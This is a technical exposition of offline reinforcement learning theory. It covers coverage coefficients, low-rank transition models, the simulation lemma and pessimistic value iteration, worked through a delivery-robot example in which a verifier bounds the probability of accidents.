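Some differences between learned and true features are harmless. Multiplying φ by an invertible matrix, with μ adjusted to match, changes neither the likelihood nor, without a ridge term, the width. With a ridge term, rotations still leave the width unchanged, but rescaling doesn't. Suppose the ice feature is 0.1 instead of 1 and the corresponding part of μ is ten times larger. With λ = 1, the width for ice falls from 0.30 to 0.095, although the data and the fitted law are the same. The limits theorists place on the size of μ rule out this particular rescaling, but an ordinary neural network has no such limits.

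The features can also be wrong in ways that no matrix can fix. Suppose a model has one more feature than the system needs, so that two hidden modes have the same next-state distribution. The fit can then split the probability between these modes in any proportion, and differently in each state, without changing any prediction, so its features can be arbitrary even if the model is perfect. If one mode is common in the data and the other is rare, the width at a state depends mostly on this arbitrary split.

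Similar questions arise for world models, which learn a compact description of what a robot observes and predict how it changes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses one method for learning such descriptions. It finds that rotating the description does no harm as long as the description, the transition model and the cost function all use the same coordinates.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions for recovering the true coordinates up to a rotation when the hidden state changes linearly, apart from noise. The behaviour policy's data must contain enough predictable signal to distinguish the true coordinates from nonlinear functions of them. To identify the effect of actions, the actions must also vary enough among visits to the same state. A behaviour policy that always takes the same action in a given state fails this requirement,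 however long the robot runs.

Learned features can still be useful on average. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a model's average error is at most ε under every policy, then for any function V with values between 0 and 1, some linear function of the learned features predicts V's expected value to within ε, also on average under every policy. This doesn't bound the error at any particular state, and a fixed dataset from one behaviour policy rarely supports the assumption that the model's average error is small under every policy. Uehara and colleagues' algorithm REP-LCB subtracts a width based on learned features, but they stress that this width isn't a pointwise error bound. Their guarantee concerns the policy's value averaged over starting states.

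### When the data include every state

*Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2023) is an important exception to the rule that learned features give no pointwise bounds. It bounds the error of a learned low-rank transition matrix in every row and every entry. The method counts how often each state follows each other state, replaces the table of counts with its best rank-r approximation, sets negative entries to zero and rescales each row to add up to 1. The singular vectors of the table serve as the features, and the method recovers them up to a rotation.

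For a system with m states and T recorded transitions, if the transition frequencies are fairly even, the largest error in any row is of order √(m/T), ignoring logarithms. A hundred transitions per state would therefore give an error of about 0.1, before constants and logarithms. Stojanovic and colleagues calculate that finding a near-optimal policy without the low-rank structure would take about m times as many samples.

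Their theorem requires a finite number of states, each of which appears in the data with positive probability, and the bound gets worse as the rarest state gets rarer. The singular vectors must also be spread over many states, and the smallest nonzero singular value can't be too far below the largest. The robot's icy states would barely meet these conditions, and the patch violates them. Its row of counts is all zeros and stays that way in the low-rank approximation, so the method assigns it a uniform distribution, which makes the robot equally likely to go from the patch to any state in the warehouse.

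## Measuring how well the data cover a policy

Few datasets include every state, so most guarantees depend on a coverage coefficient, a number that compares the states a particular policy visits with the states in the data. By most definitions it is 1 when the target policy is the behaviour policy, and it grows as the two policies diverge. The coefficient usually multiplies the bound on the squared error, so a coefficient of 100 means a verifier needs 100 times as much data for the same accuracy.

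Theorists have defined several coefficients. For the delivery robot they range from about 12 to infinity, so it matters which one a guarantee uses.

### Comparing visits

The simplest coefficient is the largest density ratio,

max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / ρ(s,a)

which many authors call the concentrability coefficient. It is finite only if the data distribution includes every state-action pair that the target policy visits. The robot's target policy spends 10% of its time on ice, and ice makes up 0.1% of the data, so the ratio is at least 100. It is exactly 100 if both distributions spread their time on each surface over its states in the same way. If the policy enters even one state that ρ never produces, the ratio is infinite. A verifier who substitutes the recorded shares for ρ gets infinity as soon as the policy enters a state missing from the recordings, and ten icy transitions can start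 from at most ten icy states.

Jiang and Xie describe a milder version that averages the squared ratio over the data. If the policy spends 1% of its time in a state that makes up 0.001% of the data, the largest ratio is at least 1,000, but this state adds only 0.01²/0.00001, or 10, to the average. This average never exceeds the largest ratio, but it is also infinite if the policy enters a state that ρ never produces.

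### Comparing model errors

Density ratios take no account of what the model could get wrong. Uehara and Sun use a ratio of errors instead:

C† = max over candidates P' of E_π[ TV(P',P)² ] / E_ρ[ TV(P',P)² ]

Here P is the true transition law, E_π is an average over the target policy's occupancy, and E_ρ is an average over the data distribution. If C† is small, any candidate model with large error under the target policy also has noticeable error on the data, so maximum likelihood can reject it.

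This coefficient is never larger than the largest density ratio. The two are equal if the candidates include every possible transition table, because one of those tables is wrong only at the pair with the largest ratio. A smaller set of candidates can give a much smaller coefficient. Suppose the only unknown is how much grip the robot's tyres lose, and a wrong value causes the same error on wet floor as on ice and none on dry floor. The policy spends 50% of its time on wet floor and ice, which together make up 10% of the data, so C† is 5.

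C† can also be infinite. A second policy might spend 50% of its time on dry floor, 40% on wet floor and 10% on the half-dry, half-wet patch. If the features are learned, one candidate may be exact everywhere except on the patch. That candidate has zero error on the data but some error under this policy, which makes C† infinite. With known features this cannot happen, because every candidate's prediction for the patch is the average of its predictions for dry and wet floor. C† is then at most 4.6.

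### Comparing directions in feature space

The relative condition number compares feature vectors instead of individual states. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data distribution and Σ_π its average over the target policy's occupancy. The coefficient is

max over directions x of (xᵀΣ_π x) / (xᵀΣ x)

The numerator is the average of (x·φ)² under the policy, and the denominator is its average over the data. The coefficient is finite if the data include every direction in feature space that the policy uses.

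For the robot's one-hot features, this means dividing the policy's share of each surface by the data's share. The ratios are 0.56 for dry floor, 4.0 for wet floor and 100 for ice, so the relative condition number is 100. It stays at 100 even if the policy enters icy states that the data never include, because all icy states have the same features. For the policy that crosses the patch, the relative condition number is 4.3, although the largest density ratio is infinite.

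For low-rank models, Uehara and Sun define the relative condition number with the true features, which the verifier doesn't know. Their guarantee also depends on the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of taking the same action in the same state. If the robot could have crossed the patch during recording but never did, that ratio is infinite for a policy that crosses it, and the guarantee fails despite the 4.3.

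Some papers use the trace of Σ_πΣ⁻¹, which adds up the ratios instead of taking the largest. For the robot it is 104.6. The trace is also the policy's average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which is n times the squared width from the ridge estimate if the ridge term is negligible. Jiang and Xie note that the trace can be up to d times the relative condition number, although Uehara and colleagues call the two definitions equivalent. The ratio reaches d for the behaviour policy, which has a relative condition number of 1 and a trace of d.

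### Averaging the features first

The smallest coefficient uses only the policy's average feature vector, ν = E_π[φ]. The mean-feature measure is

νᵀΣ⁻¹ν = max over directions x of (x·ν)² / (xᵀΣ x)

For the robot, ν is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the measure is 0.5²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.099 + 0.1²/0.001, or 11.9.

To see why this is so much smaller than 100, suppose the model overestimates the collision rate on ice by e and is right elsewhere. Under the policy, the average squared error is 0.1e², but the average error is 0.1e, and its square is only 0.01e². The average squared error on the data is 0.001e², so the ratio is 100 if the verifier squares the policy's errors before averaging them and 10 if the verifier averages first. The smaller ratio is the relevant one for estimating a policy's value, because the value depends on the average error.

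Averaging first also lets errors cancel. Suppose one feature is +1 when the robot turns left, −1 when it turns right and 0 when it goes straight. If the policy turns left and right equally often, this feature averages zero. A linear model that overestimates the risk of left turns because of this feature underestimates the risk of right turns by the same amount. The verifier can therefore estimate the policy's average risk per step even if the data contain no turns. But the estimate for left turns alone could be badly wrong, and the relative condition number is infinite.

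This is why only some guarantees can use the mean-feature measure. According to Jiang and Xie, it is enough for estimating the value of a fixed policy, and for pessimistic methods that take the lowest value among the value functions consistent with the data. It isn't enough when the estimated value function has to be accurate across states, or for PEVI, which subtracts a penalty at every state. These penalties are never negative, so those for left and right turns add up instead of cancelling. The corresponding coefficient for PEVI is roughly the square of the policy's average of √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), which is 24.6 for the robot.

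The measure also cannot be applied directly to the maximum likelihood guarantee. That guarantee bounds a squared total variation distance, which is never negative, so errors in different states cannot cancel.

| Coefficient | Target policy | Behaviour policy | Policy that crosses the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | At least 100, possibly infinite | 1 | Infinite |
| Model-based coefficient, known features | At most 100 | 1 | At most 4.6 |
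| Relative condition number | 100 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Trace | 104.6 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Squared average width (PEVI) | 24.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Mean-feature measure | 11.9 | 1 | 2.4 |

The mean-feature measure is never larger than the relative condition number, which is never larger than either the trace or the largest density ratio. The trace can exceed the largest density ratio, as it does for the behaviour policy. PEVI's coefficient lies between the mean-feature measure and the trace, but it can be smaller or larger than the relative condition number. The model-based coefficient is never larger than the largest density ratio, but how it compares with the other measures depends on the candidate models.

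### Covering one policy or every policy

Each of these coefficients describes a single policy. Partial coverage means the coefficient is finite, and preferably small, for one policy of interest. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, calls this single-policy coverage and contrasts it with all-policy coverage, where one bound on the density ratio holds for every policy.

All-policy coverage is demanding. Che gives the example of the board game Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy. Data spread evenly over all positions would satisfy the condition, but the density ratio would be about as large as the number of positions. Jiang and Xie describe a tree-shaped system, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and twenty steps there are about a million paths, so for any data distribution, some policy has a density ratio of at least a million.

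Feature directions are easier to cover because there are only d of them. If the robot's data came equally from dry floor, wet floor and ice, the relative condition number would be at most 3 for every policy that stays on those surfaces. In general, if feature vectors have length at most 1, every policy's relative condition number is at most 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For the robot's actual data, this limit is 1/0.001, or 1,000, and a policy that stayed on ice would reach it.

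Good coverage helps only when combined with assumptions about the system. Che's summary of known results includes one showing that a near-optimal policy can be found in linear MDPs when the data cover one good policy. But if we assume only that every policy's value function is linear in the features, some systems require an impractically large amount of data with any algorithm, even when the data cover all feature directions.

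### How accurately a fixed policy can be evaluated

Duan and Wang show that, for a fixed policy and known features, the mean-feature measure largely determines how accurate any estimate can be. Their estimator sets the value after the end of the run to zero, then works backwards from the last step, regressing the reward plus the estimated next value on the features at each step.

A small model of how the features evolve gives the same answer. For each recorded next state, the verifier looks up what the target policy would do there and notes the resulting features. Regressing these on the current features gives a d × d matrix M̂. On the robot's pure surfaces, M̂ is a table of how often each surface would lead to each other surface under the target policy. Repeatedly multiplying the starting features by M̂ predicts the policy's average features at every later step without running the policy.

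If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and runs last H steps, the error is at most of order

H² · √( (1 + χ²) / N )

plus terms that shrink like 1/N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. Here χ² is a restricted chi-square divergence. The ordinary chi-square divergence compares two distributions in every detail, whereas this version compares them only through functions that are linear in the features. For such functions, 1 + χ² is the mean-feature measure, with early steps counting for more because an early error can affect more of the later reward. If the robot's shares are the same at every step, χ² is 10.9.

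Duan and Wang's example of poor coverage can be restated in terms of floors. Suppose half the data come from a patch that is 60% dry and 40% wet, half come from one that is 40% dry and 60% wet, and the target policy stays on dry floor. The mean-feature measure is then 26, because the verifier has to infer the behaviour of dry floor from a small difference between two similar mixtures. If the patches are 51% and 49% dry, the measure rises to 2,501, and if they are identical, it is infinite.

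The upper bound applies only once N is large enough. For the robot, with H = 100 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than 300 trillion transitions. The estimator may work well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Duan and Wang also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form. Whatever estimator the verifier uses, its error on some system very close to the given one is at least a constant times √((1 + χ²)/N) with probability at least 1/6, with the same kind of weighting over steps. The proof slightly changes the transition law in a direction that the data rarely include and the target policy often uses. The change is too small to detect in N transitions but still shifts the policy's value. For example, ten icy transitions can't reliably distinguish a 20% collision rate on ice from a 30% rate. A policy that spends 10% of its time on ice would collide there on 2%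 of all its steps at the lower rate and 3% at the higher rate.

The lower bound assumes that some states have at least three quarters of the maximum possible value and others have at most one quarter. It also assumes that the behaviour policy has some minimum chance of reaching each group from any state. A system where accidents are rare from every state doesn't meet these assumptions, so its accident probability may be easier to estimate than the bound suggests.

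### What a verifier can compute

With known features, the verifier can estimate Σ from the recordings. The inverse of Σ's smallest eigenvalue is an upper bound on the relative condition number of every policy, so the verifier doesn't need to know where a policy goes. Because of sampling error, ten icy transitions out of 10,000 are consistent with a true share of ice between about 0.05% and 0.18%, so the robot's bound, estimated at 1,000, could be anywhere from about 540 to 2,100.

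Computing the coefficient for a particular policy also requires the policy's occupancy, which the verifier knows in a one-step problem but not over many steps. Jiang and Xie therefore say the largest density ratio is generally inaccessible. Steier recommends estimating substitutes, such as density ratios and ridge leverage scores, and withholding deployment if they indicate poor coverage. A ridge leverage score is the squared width of the ridge estimate, so the verifier still must know which states and actions the policy will visit.

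Estimating a policy's occupancy by simulating the policy in the fitted model can fail where coverage is worst. Suppose the robot reaches ice only by sliding there from wet floor, which happens on 0.1% of its steps on wet floor, and then stays on ice for 250 steps on average. These figures are consistent with a policy that spends 40% of its time on wet floor and 10% on ice. There is a 37% chance that none of the 990 wet-floor transitions in the data includes such a slide. If none does, the fitted model predicts that the robot never reaches ice, and the estimated mean-feature measure is 2.3 instead of 11.9.

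Duan and Wang nevertheless derive a valid confidence bound from the simulated features. It has the form

Σₕ (H − h + 1) · √( ν̂ₕᵀ Λ⁻¹ ν̂ₕ ) · κ

where ν̂ₕ is the predicted average feature vector at step h, and κ depends on the number of features, the amount of data and the confidence level. The bound holds because the error in the estimated value can be written exactly as a sum of one-step regression errors along the simulated path, each involving the true value function. In the example with the missing slides, κ allows for the possibility that the wet-floor data missed a rare but costly outcome. The verifier can therefore have a valid bound on the value without having an accurate estimate of coverage.

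But the bound is very loose. For the robot, with λ = 1, H = 100 and 95% confidence, κ is about 111. If the policy's average features are the same at every step, the error bound is almost 190 times the largest possible total reward.

In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) obtain a coefficient from data under the weaker assumption that only the target policy's value function is linear in the known features. The transition law can be nonlinear. Their method finds the best linear prediction of the next features from the current ones, then applies that prediction repeatedly from the starting features. The coefficient is the mean-feature measure of the resulting path. In a linear MDP, given unlimited data, this path matches the policy's true average features, so the coefficient equals the ordinary mean-feature measure. With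 a separate feature for every state-action pair, the coefficient equals the average squared density ratio.

Outside linear MDPs, the path may differ from the policy's real path or even grow without limit. The verifier should therefore read it as a description of how errors spread through the estimate, not as a prediction of where the policy goes.

Amortila and colleagues prove two bounds, one using the true coefficient and the other using its estimate from the data. The first has no factor of d in its main term, but it holds only above a sample size that depends on unknown properties of the system. The second has no such threshold, but its squared error is proportional to d + log(1/δ). The verifier can calculate everything in the second bound except an unspecified universal constant.

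A low coefficient can also result from features that are too crude. If the robot's features combined wet floor and ice as "slippery", the target policy would spend half its time on a surface that makes up 10% of the data. The relative condition number would fall from 100 to 5 and the mean-feature measure from 11.9 to 2.8, even though the data hadn't changed. If ice is more dangerous than wet floor, the value function isn't linear in the cruder features, and neither guarantee applies.

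When the features are learned, the relative condition number in the guarantees cannot be calculated, because it uses the true φ. A coefficient computed from the fitted features is as unreliable as a width computed from them. The model-based coefficient does not require a choice of features, but it does require the true law. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines a Bayesian version that averages over a posterior on models, and proves that it is never larger than a worst-case version based on Uehara and Sun's coefficient. The smaller number is not necessarily safer for a verifier. If two candidate models differ only on the patch, the data do not change their relative probabilities under the prior, so the average partly reflects the choice of prior.

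The verifier can bound coverage without knowing the features or the transition law in one case, when a known fraction λ of the data comes from the target policy. The data distribution then gives every state-action pair at least λ times the target policy's occupancy, so the largest density ratio is at most 1/λ. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) mixed data from the target policy with data from a very different policy, and most of the evaluation methods it tested became less accurate as λ fell towards zero.

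For example, if 1,000 of the robot's 10,000 transitions came from the target policy, no density ratio could exceed 10, and the mean-feature measure would fall from 11.9 to about 2.4. Collecting those transitions would require running the unapproved policy on the real robot, and a state the policy enters once in a million steps would probably still be missing.

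## How a low-rank model's accuracy carries over to another policy

A coverage coefficient compares a policy with the data, but a verifier needs a bound on the error in the policy's value. For a low-rank model with learned features, the proof of such a bound adds up the model's one-step errors along the policy's path, then bounds them using the model's average error on the data.

### One-step errors add up along a run

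Let e(s,a) be the total variation distance between P̂(·|s,a) and P(·|s,a), and suppose the verifier wants the probability of an accident within H steps. Imagine a run that takes its first h transitions from the real system and the rest from the model, while the same policy chooses the actions throughout. Let W(h) be the probability of an accident in such a run. Then W(0) is the model's prediction and W(H) is the true probability, so

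V(π,P̂) − V(π,P) = [W(0) − W(1)] + [W(1) − W(2)] + … + [W(H−1) − W(H)]

The runs behind W(h) and W(h+1) differ only in the transition out of the state at step h. Before it, both follow the real system, and after it, both follow the model. The difference is therefore

W(h) − W(h+1) = E_π[ Σ ( P̂(s'|s_h,a_h) − P(s'|s_h,a_h) ) · V̂(s') ]

where the sum runs over next states, E_π averages over where the policy goes in the real system, and V̂(s') is the model's probability of an accident from s' onwards. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most the average of e at step h. Adding up the steps gives

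| V(π,P̂) − V(π,P) | ≤ Σₕ E_π[ e(s_h,a_h) ]

Theorists call this result the simulation lemma, and Agarwal and colleagues prove their version with the same kind of telescoping sum. With discounting and a value between 0 and 1, the version by Uehara and colleagues implies that the error is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average of e over the policy's occupancy.

### Why the horizon appears squared

The bound grows with the number of steps, H, because the model can be wrong at each one. Suppose a collision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening at each step, and the model gives it zero probability but is otherwise right. Over 100 steps, the true probability of a collision is 9.5%, so the model is off by 9.5 percentage points. The lemma allows an error of 10 points, so the factor H is close to unavoidable.

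Bounds on a policy's total reward usually contain H² instead. A wrong transition can change the reward at every later step, so if the reward can reach 1 at each step, V̂ can be as large as the number of steps left. Over 100 steps these numbers add up to 4,950, or about H²/2, so an error of 0.001 per step could change the total reward by 4.95. That is only about 5% of the maximum total reward of 100, so the second factor of H mostly reflects the scale on which total reward is measured. The guarantee by Uehara and Sun contains 1/(1−γ)² for the same reason. An accident probability can't exceed 1, so a bound on it needs only one factor of the horizon.

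The bound is still loose. For the delivery robot, 10,000 transitions guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.058 on the data. Over 100 steps, this gives a bound of 5.8 on a probability, even for the behaviour policy itself. Reducing that bound to 0.01 would take about 3.4 billion transitions.

### One step back, the error is linear in the features

The simulation lemma averages the model's errors over the states and actions the target policy visits, while maximum likelihood bounds their average over the data. The largest density ratio between these two distributions could turn the second average into a bound on the first, but low rank allows an argument with weaker assumptions, which Uehara and colleagues call a one-step-back inequality.

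Suppose the system is at the pair (s,a). The policy will choose an action a' at the next state s', and the expected error there is

E[ e(s',a') | s,a ] = Σ φ(s,a)·μ(s') · Σ π(a'|s') e(s',a') = φ(s,a)·v

where the first sum runs over next states, the second over actions, and

v = Σ μ(s') · Σ π(a'|s') e(s',a')

Here φ and μ are the true features, not the fitted ones. The error e can vary in any way from state to state, but its expected value given the previous state and action depends on only d numbers. If the features are probabilities of hidden modes, the first entry of v is the model's average error over the states that the first mode produces when the target policy chooses the actions there.

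This works because a policy has limited control over which states it reaches. It can cross wet floor more often, but it can't control which of the many possible next states follows. If the model is badly wrong at a few of those states, the policy can't visit them more often without also visiting the others more often.

The argument also shows that a policy whose features stay in the covered directions can only move to states that could have appeared in the data, even if some of them are missing from the 10,000 recorded transitions. If no pair in the data distribution could lead to s', then φ·μ(s') is zero for all of those pairs. It is therefore zero for any linear combination of their features, so the policy can't move to s'.

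### From the data's error to the policy's error

Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data distribution, again with the true features. If the policy's features stay in directions that the data include, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[ φ·v ] ≤ E_π[ √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) ] · √( vᵀΣv )

where Σ⁻¹ inverts Σ on those directions only. The first factor measures how far the policy's features are from those in the data. Its square is at most the policy's average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. By the definition of the relative condition number C, this is at most C times the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over the data, which is exactly the rank of Σ. So the first factor is at most √(C·rank(Σ)).

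The second factor measures the model's error one step after the recorded pairs. The term vᵀΣv is the average of (φ·v)² over the data, and φ·v is the expected error at the next step. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so vᵀΣv is at most the average of e² at the next step, where the target policy chooses the action.

But the behaviour policy, π_b, chose the actions in the data. Let ω be the largest value of the ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π is the target policy. Since e² is never negative, its average under the target policy's actions is at most ω times its average under the behaviour policy's actions. When the behaviour policy chooses the actions, the next state-action pairs are ones it visits, so the maximum likelihood guarantee covers them.

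Write ε² for the average of e² over the data. If the data come from the behaviour policy's discounted occupancy, the whole argument gives

E_π[ e ] ≤ √( γ · C · rank(Σ) · ω · ε² ) + √( (1−γ) · ω · ε² )

where E_π now averages over the target policy's occupancy. The second term covers the first step of a run, which has no previous step. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so only their actions can differ there. Uehara and Sun have the same three factors, C, rank(Σ) and ω, under the square root in their guarantee for low-rank models. They point out that the rank can be much smaller than d if the data lie in only a few directions.

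A verifier judging a single policy can get a tighter bound by averaging the features first. The expected error φ·v is linear in φ, so its average under the policy is ν·v, where ν is the policy's average feature vector. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to ν replaces C·rank(Σ) with the mean-feature measure νᵀΣ⁻¹ν. This works even though total variation errors at different states can't cancel.

For the robot's target policy, C·rank(Σ) is 300 and the mean-feature measure is 11.9. If ω is 2 and γ is 0.99, using the mean-feature measure instead of C·rank(Σ) lowers the bound on the average one-step error from 1.4, which is uninformative, to 0.29. The simulation lemma then multiplies this by 99, so the result is still not a useful bound on the probability of an accident.

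### Corollary 5 of FLAMBE

Agarwal and colleagues state the central inequality as Corollary 5. In their setting, the robot follows some policy up to step h and then chooses uniformly among A actions. They define a vector v̄ like v, but with this uniform choice in place of the target policy's:

v̄ = Σ μ(s') · (1/A) Σ e(s',a')

Suppose one policy collects n such transitions and there are N candidate models. With probability at least 1−δ,

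v̄ᵀ( Σ + λI )v̄ ≤ λd + 2 log(N/δ) / n

where Σ now describes the true features at step h−1, and λ is a small positive number that appears only in the proof. The last term is the familiar maximum likelihood bound, carried back one step. The term λd appears because the scaling of μ limits the length of v̄ to √d. If several policies collect n transitions each, Σ becomes the sum of their second-moment matrices and the right-hand side stays the same.

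No policy gives an action more than A times its uniform probability, so the target policy's expected error at step h is at most

A · E_π[ √( φᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ ) ] · √( λd + 2 log(N/δ)/n )

The number of actions, A, is outside the square root because Agarwal and colleagues switch actions before squaring the error. Uehara and colleagues switch afterwards, which reduces the factor to √A. With ten actions, the factor is about 3.2 instead of 10.

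The λ term lets the formula apply when the data miss some directions, but it adds no information about them. If φ has length 1 and points in a missing direction, the square root containing φ is 1/√λ, and the product of the two square roots is at least √d. Since e never exceeds 1, this bound is useless. Agarwal and colleagues handle such directions separately, by halting the run whenever the policy uses one.

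### A new corridor reached from wet floor

Suppose the delivery robot makes two-step runs. In the first step, it crosses either dry or wet floor. If it crosses wet floor, its wheels slip and it ends up at one of 5,000 equally likely positions in a new corridor. In the second step, it turns left or right.

The behaviour policy crosses wet floor in 10% of runs and turns left half the time, while the target policy always does both. In 10,000 recorded runs, the robot enters the corridor about 1,000 times and turns left there about 500 times. For about nine in ten positions, the data contain no left turn, so a verifier who counts visits to individual positions will find no precedent for most of the target policy's second steps.

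The first-step features are (1, 0) for dry floor and (0, 1) for wet floor, so Σ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal. The relative condition number is 1/0.1, or 10, and the action ratio in the corridor is 1/0.5, or 2. With a million candidates for the second-step law, the average squared error of maximum likelihood on second steps is at most 0.0034. The rank contributes another factor of 2, so the target policy's average error in the corridor is at most √(10 × 2 × 2 × 0.0034), or 0.37. Averaging the features first removes the rank factor and lowers the bound to 0.26.

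A direct calculation confirms the lower figure. Left turns in the corridor make up 5% of the recorded second steps, and the square root of 0.0034/0.05 is 0.26. The low-rank argument gives the same figure from the coverage of two surfaces and two actions, without any information about the 5,000 positions.

The bound still limits only the average error, so the fitted law could be completely wrong about left turns at about 7% of the positions, and the verifier wouldn't know which ones. The first step adds an error of up to √(10 × 0.0034), or 0.18, so the error in the predicted accident probability is at most 0.44 over both steps. Reducing that limit to 0.01 would take about 20 million runs.

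Now suppose the behaviour policy always turned right in the corridor, and nothing else changes.

| Factor | Behaviour policy turns left half the time | Behaviour policy never turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Relative condition number at the first step | 10 | 10 |
| Rank of Σ | 2 | 2 |
| Largest action ratio in the corridor | 2 | Infinite |
| Bound on the average error in the corridor | 0.26 | None |

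The robot has still entered the corridor about 1,000 times, but no bound is possible. Suppose one candidate predicts that a left turn leads to a clear passage, another predicts that it leads down a stairwell, and the two agree about everything else. They assign the same probability to every recorded transition, so maximum likelihood could return either. If it returns the wrong one, the error on the data is zero and the error on the target policy's second step is 1. The model would predict that every run is safe when every run ends in the stairwell. Recording more right turns wouldn't help, because both candidates predict the same outcomes for them.

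A few left turns would make a bound possible again, but a tight bound would take many runs. If the behaviour policy turned left 1% of the time, the action ratio would be 100, and the robot would need 500,000 runs to bring the bound back to 0.26.

### Why low rank does not cover the actions

Low rank restricts how the system moves to its next state, but not how the policy picks its next action. When the features are learned, data about one action, such as a right turn, can't determine the features of another, such as a left turn. If the features were known, this problem would disappear as long as the data covered the left turn's feature direction. Agarwal and colleagues note that their bound depends on the number of actions, unlike earlier results for known features, and believe that removing this dependence would require further assumptions about the candidate features.

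Uehara and Sun point out that a finite action ratio is still a much weaker requirement than a finite density ratio. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the action ratio is at most 2, however many states there are. Each one-step error also involves only a single factor of 2, because the model and the coverage of features account for the earlier steps, whereas a verifier that reweights whole runs multiplies the ratios from every step.

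Uehara and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires the largest value of 1/π_b(a|s) to be finite over all actions, including those the target policy never takes. They call this assumption mild because it doesn't involve the transition law. It is mild if an engineer can add randomness to the recorded controller, but many recordings come from controllers that always take the same action in a given state. The ratio is then infinite for any target policy that takes a different action there. With continuous actions, the ratio can be infinite even if the behaviour policy is random, for example when it spreads its steering angles over a range and the target policy always picks one exact angle.

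Later work has kept the requirement. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that must respect a safety constraint, and they add random actions so that it can learn the features. If the learner keeps choosing these actions uniformly, the total reward shortfall of the policies it returns grows like √K over K rounds, which matches the rate for known features. When they include the random actions in the shortfall, the best rate they obtain is K^(3/4). They note that such actions can cause real collisions during training, even if the final policy is safe.

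### The same argument inside the learned model

The bounds above use the true features, so a verifier can't compute them. Uehara and colleagues also prove a version with the fitted features φ̂, by following the policy in the learned model instead of the real system. The simulation lemma also holds with P and P̂ exchanged. It then weights the one-step errors by where the policy goes in the model, and replaces V̂ with the true value function, which also lies between 0 and 1 for an accident probability.

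In the learned model, the next state comes from φ̂·μ̂, so the expected error one step later is linear in φ̂. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the policy's error by a product of two factors. The first is the policy's average width, computed from the learned features along simulated runs. The second involves next states that the model predicts from the recorded pairs. Replacing these with real next states changes the expected error by at most e(s,a), and maximum likelihood bounds the average of e² on the data.

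This doesn't make the width a bound on the error at individual states. It also gives no bound for a policy that crosses the half-dry, half-wet patch if the behaviour policy could have crossed it but never did. If the behaviour policy had crossed the patch at least half as often as the target policy would from the same states, a mistake there would count towards the average error on the data, which maximum likelihood keeps small.

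The proof also requires the recorded feature vectors to represent the data distribution for every candidate φ at once. Uehara and colleagues ensure this with a ridge term λ of order d·log(N/δ), which is about 50 for the robot before constants. This λ is five times the number of icy transitions and makes the bound for ice larger than 1. The average width can be informative on better-covered surfaces.

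## Pessimistic estimates and the lower bounds they give

A pessimistic method scores a policy below the model's prediction, by enough to allow for the model's errors. If the score is a true lower bound on the policy's value, a verifier can approve the policy whenever the score meets the requirement. Here, a policy's value is the probability that a run ends without an accident, so a lower bound on the value gives an upper bound on the probability of an accident.

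### Why the best-looking policy looks too good

Jin, Yang and Wang explain the need for pessimism with a bandit, a decision problem with one state and one step. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain an action N times, its average recorded reward differs from its true mean by a random error with a standard deviation of 1/√N. This error is as likely to be positive as negative for an action picked in advance, but it is usually positive for the action with the highest recorded average, because an action ranks highest partly by luck. If ten actions all have a true mean of zero and the data contain each of them once, the highest recorded reward will be about 1.5 on average.

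Luck can inflate the estimated value of an action most when the action has rarely been tried. Suppose a robot has driven its main route 1,000 times, with a 5% chance of a collision on each trip. It has also driven twenty side routes ten times each, with a 10% chance of a collision on each trip. There is a 99.98% chance that at least one side route has no recorded collisions. A planner that uses the recorded rates will then choose such a route and predict no collisions, although the risk is twice that of the main route.

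Jin, Yang and Wang call this spurious correlation, because the choice of policy and the errors in the estimate depend on the same data. It also affects a verifier who did not choose the policy, since the engineers may have tuned the policy on the recordings the verifier uses to check it.

Adding a margin for uncertainty before comparing the routes fixes this. Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence for all 21 routes together, gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points for the main route and 55 for each side route. The main route then scores about 10.5% and every side route scores at least 55%, so the planner stays on the main route.

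### PEVI: subtracting the width

PEVI applies this idea to linear models with known features. It sets the estimated value after the last step to zero and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. Use ridge regression to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state from the features.
2. Subtract β times the elliptical width at each state-action pair.
3. Clip the result to the range of possible values.
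4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's estimated value.

A verifier who wants to evaluate a given policy can use that policy's action in the last line instead of the best one.

The estimate is then a lower bound at every state, as long as β times the width bounds the regression error. Suppose none of the estimated values at the next step is too high. Their true average is then no higher than the policy's true value. The regression can overestimate that average by at most β times the width, and PEVI subtracts that amount, so the estimate at the current step is not too high either. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

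Each step can lower the estimate by up to twice the penalty, once for the subtraction and once for a regression error in the same direction. The gap between a policy's true value and its lower bound is therefore at most

2β · Σₕ E_π[ √( φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ ) ]

where the average follows the policy in the real system. When PEVI chooses its own policy, Jin, Yang and Wang prove that the policy falls short of the best one by at most this sum, calculated along the best policy's path. The data can therefore say nothing about bad policies without weakening the guarantee. If the data cover the best policy well, the shortfall is of order d^(3/2)·H²/√K for K recorded runs, ignoring logarithms. They also show that no algorithm can do better than PEVI by more than factors of d and H.

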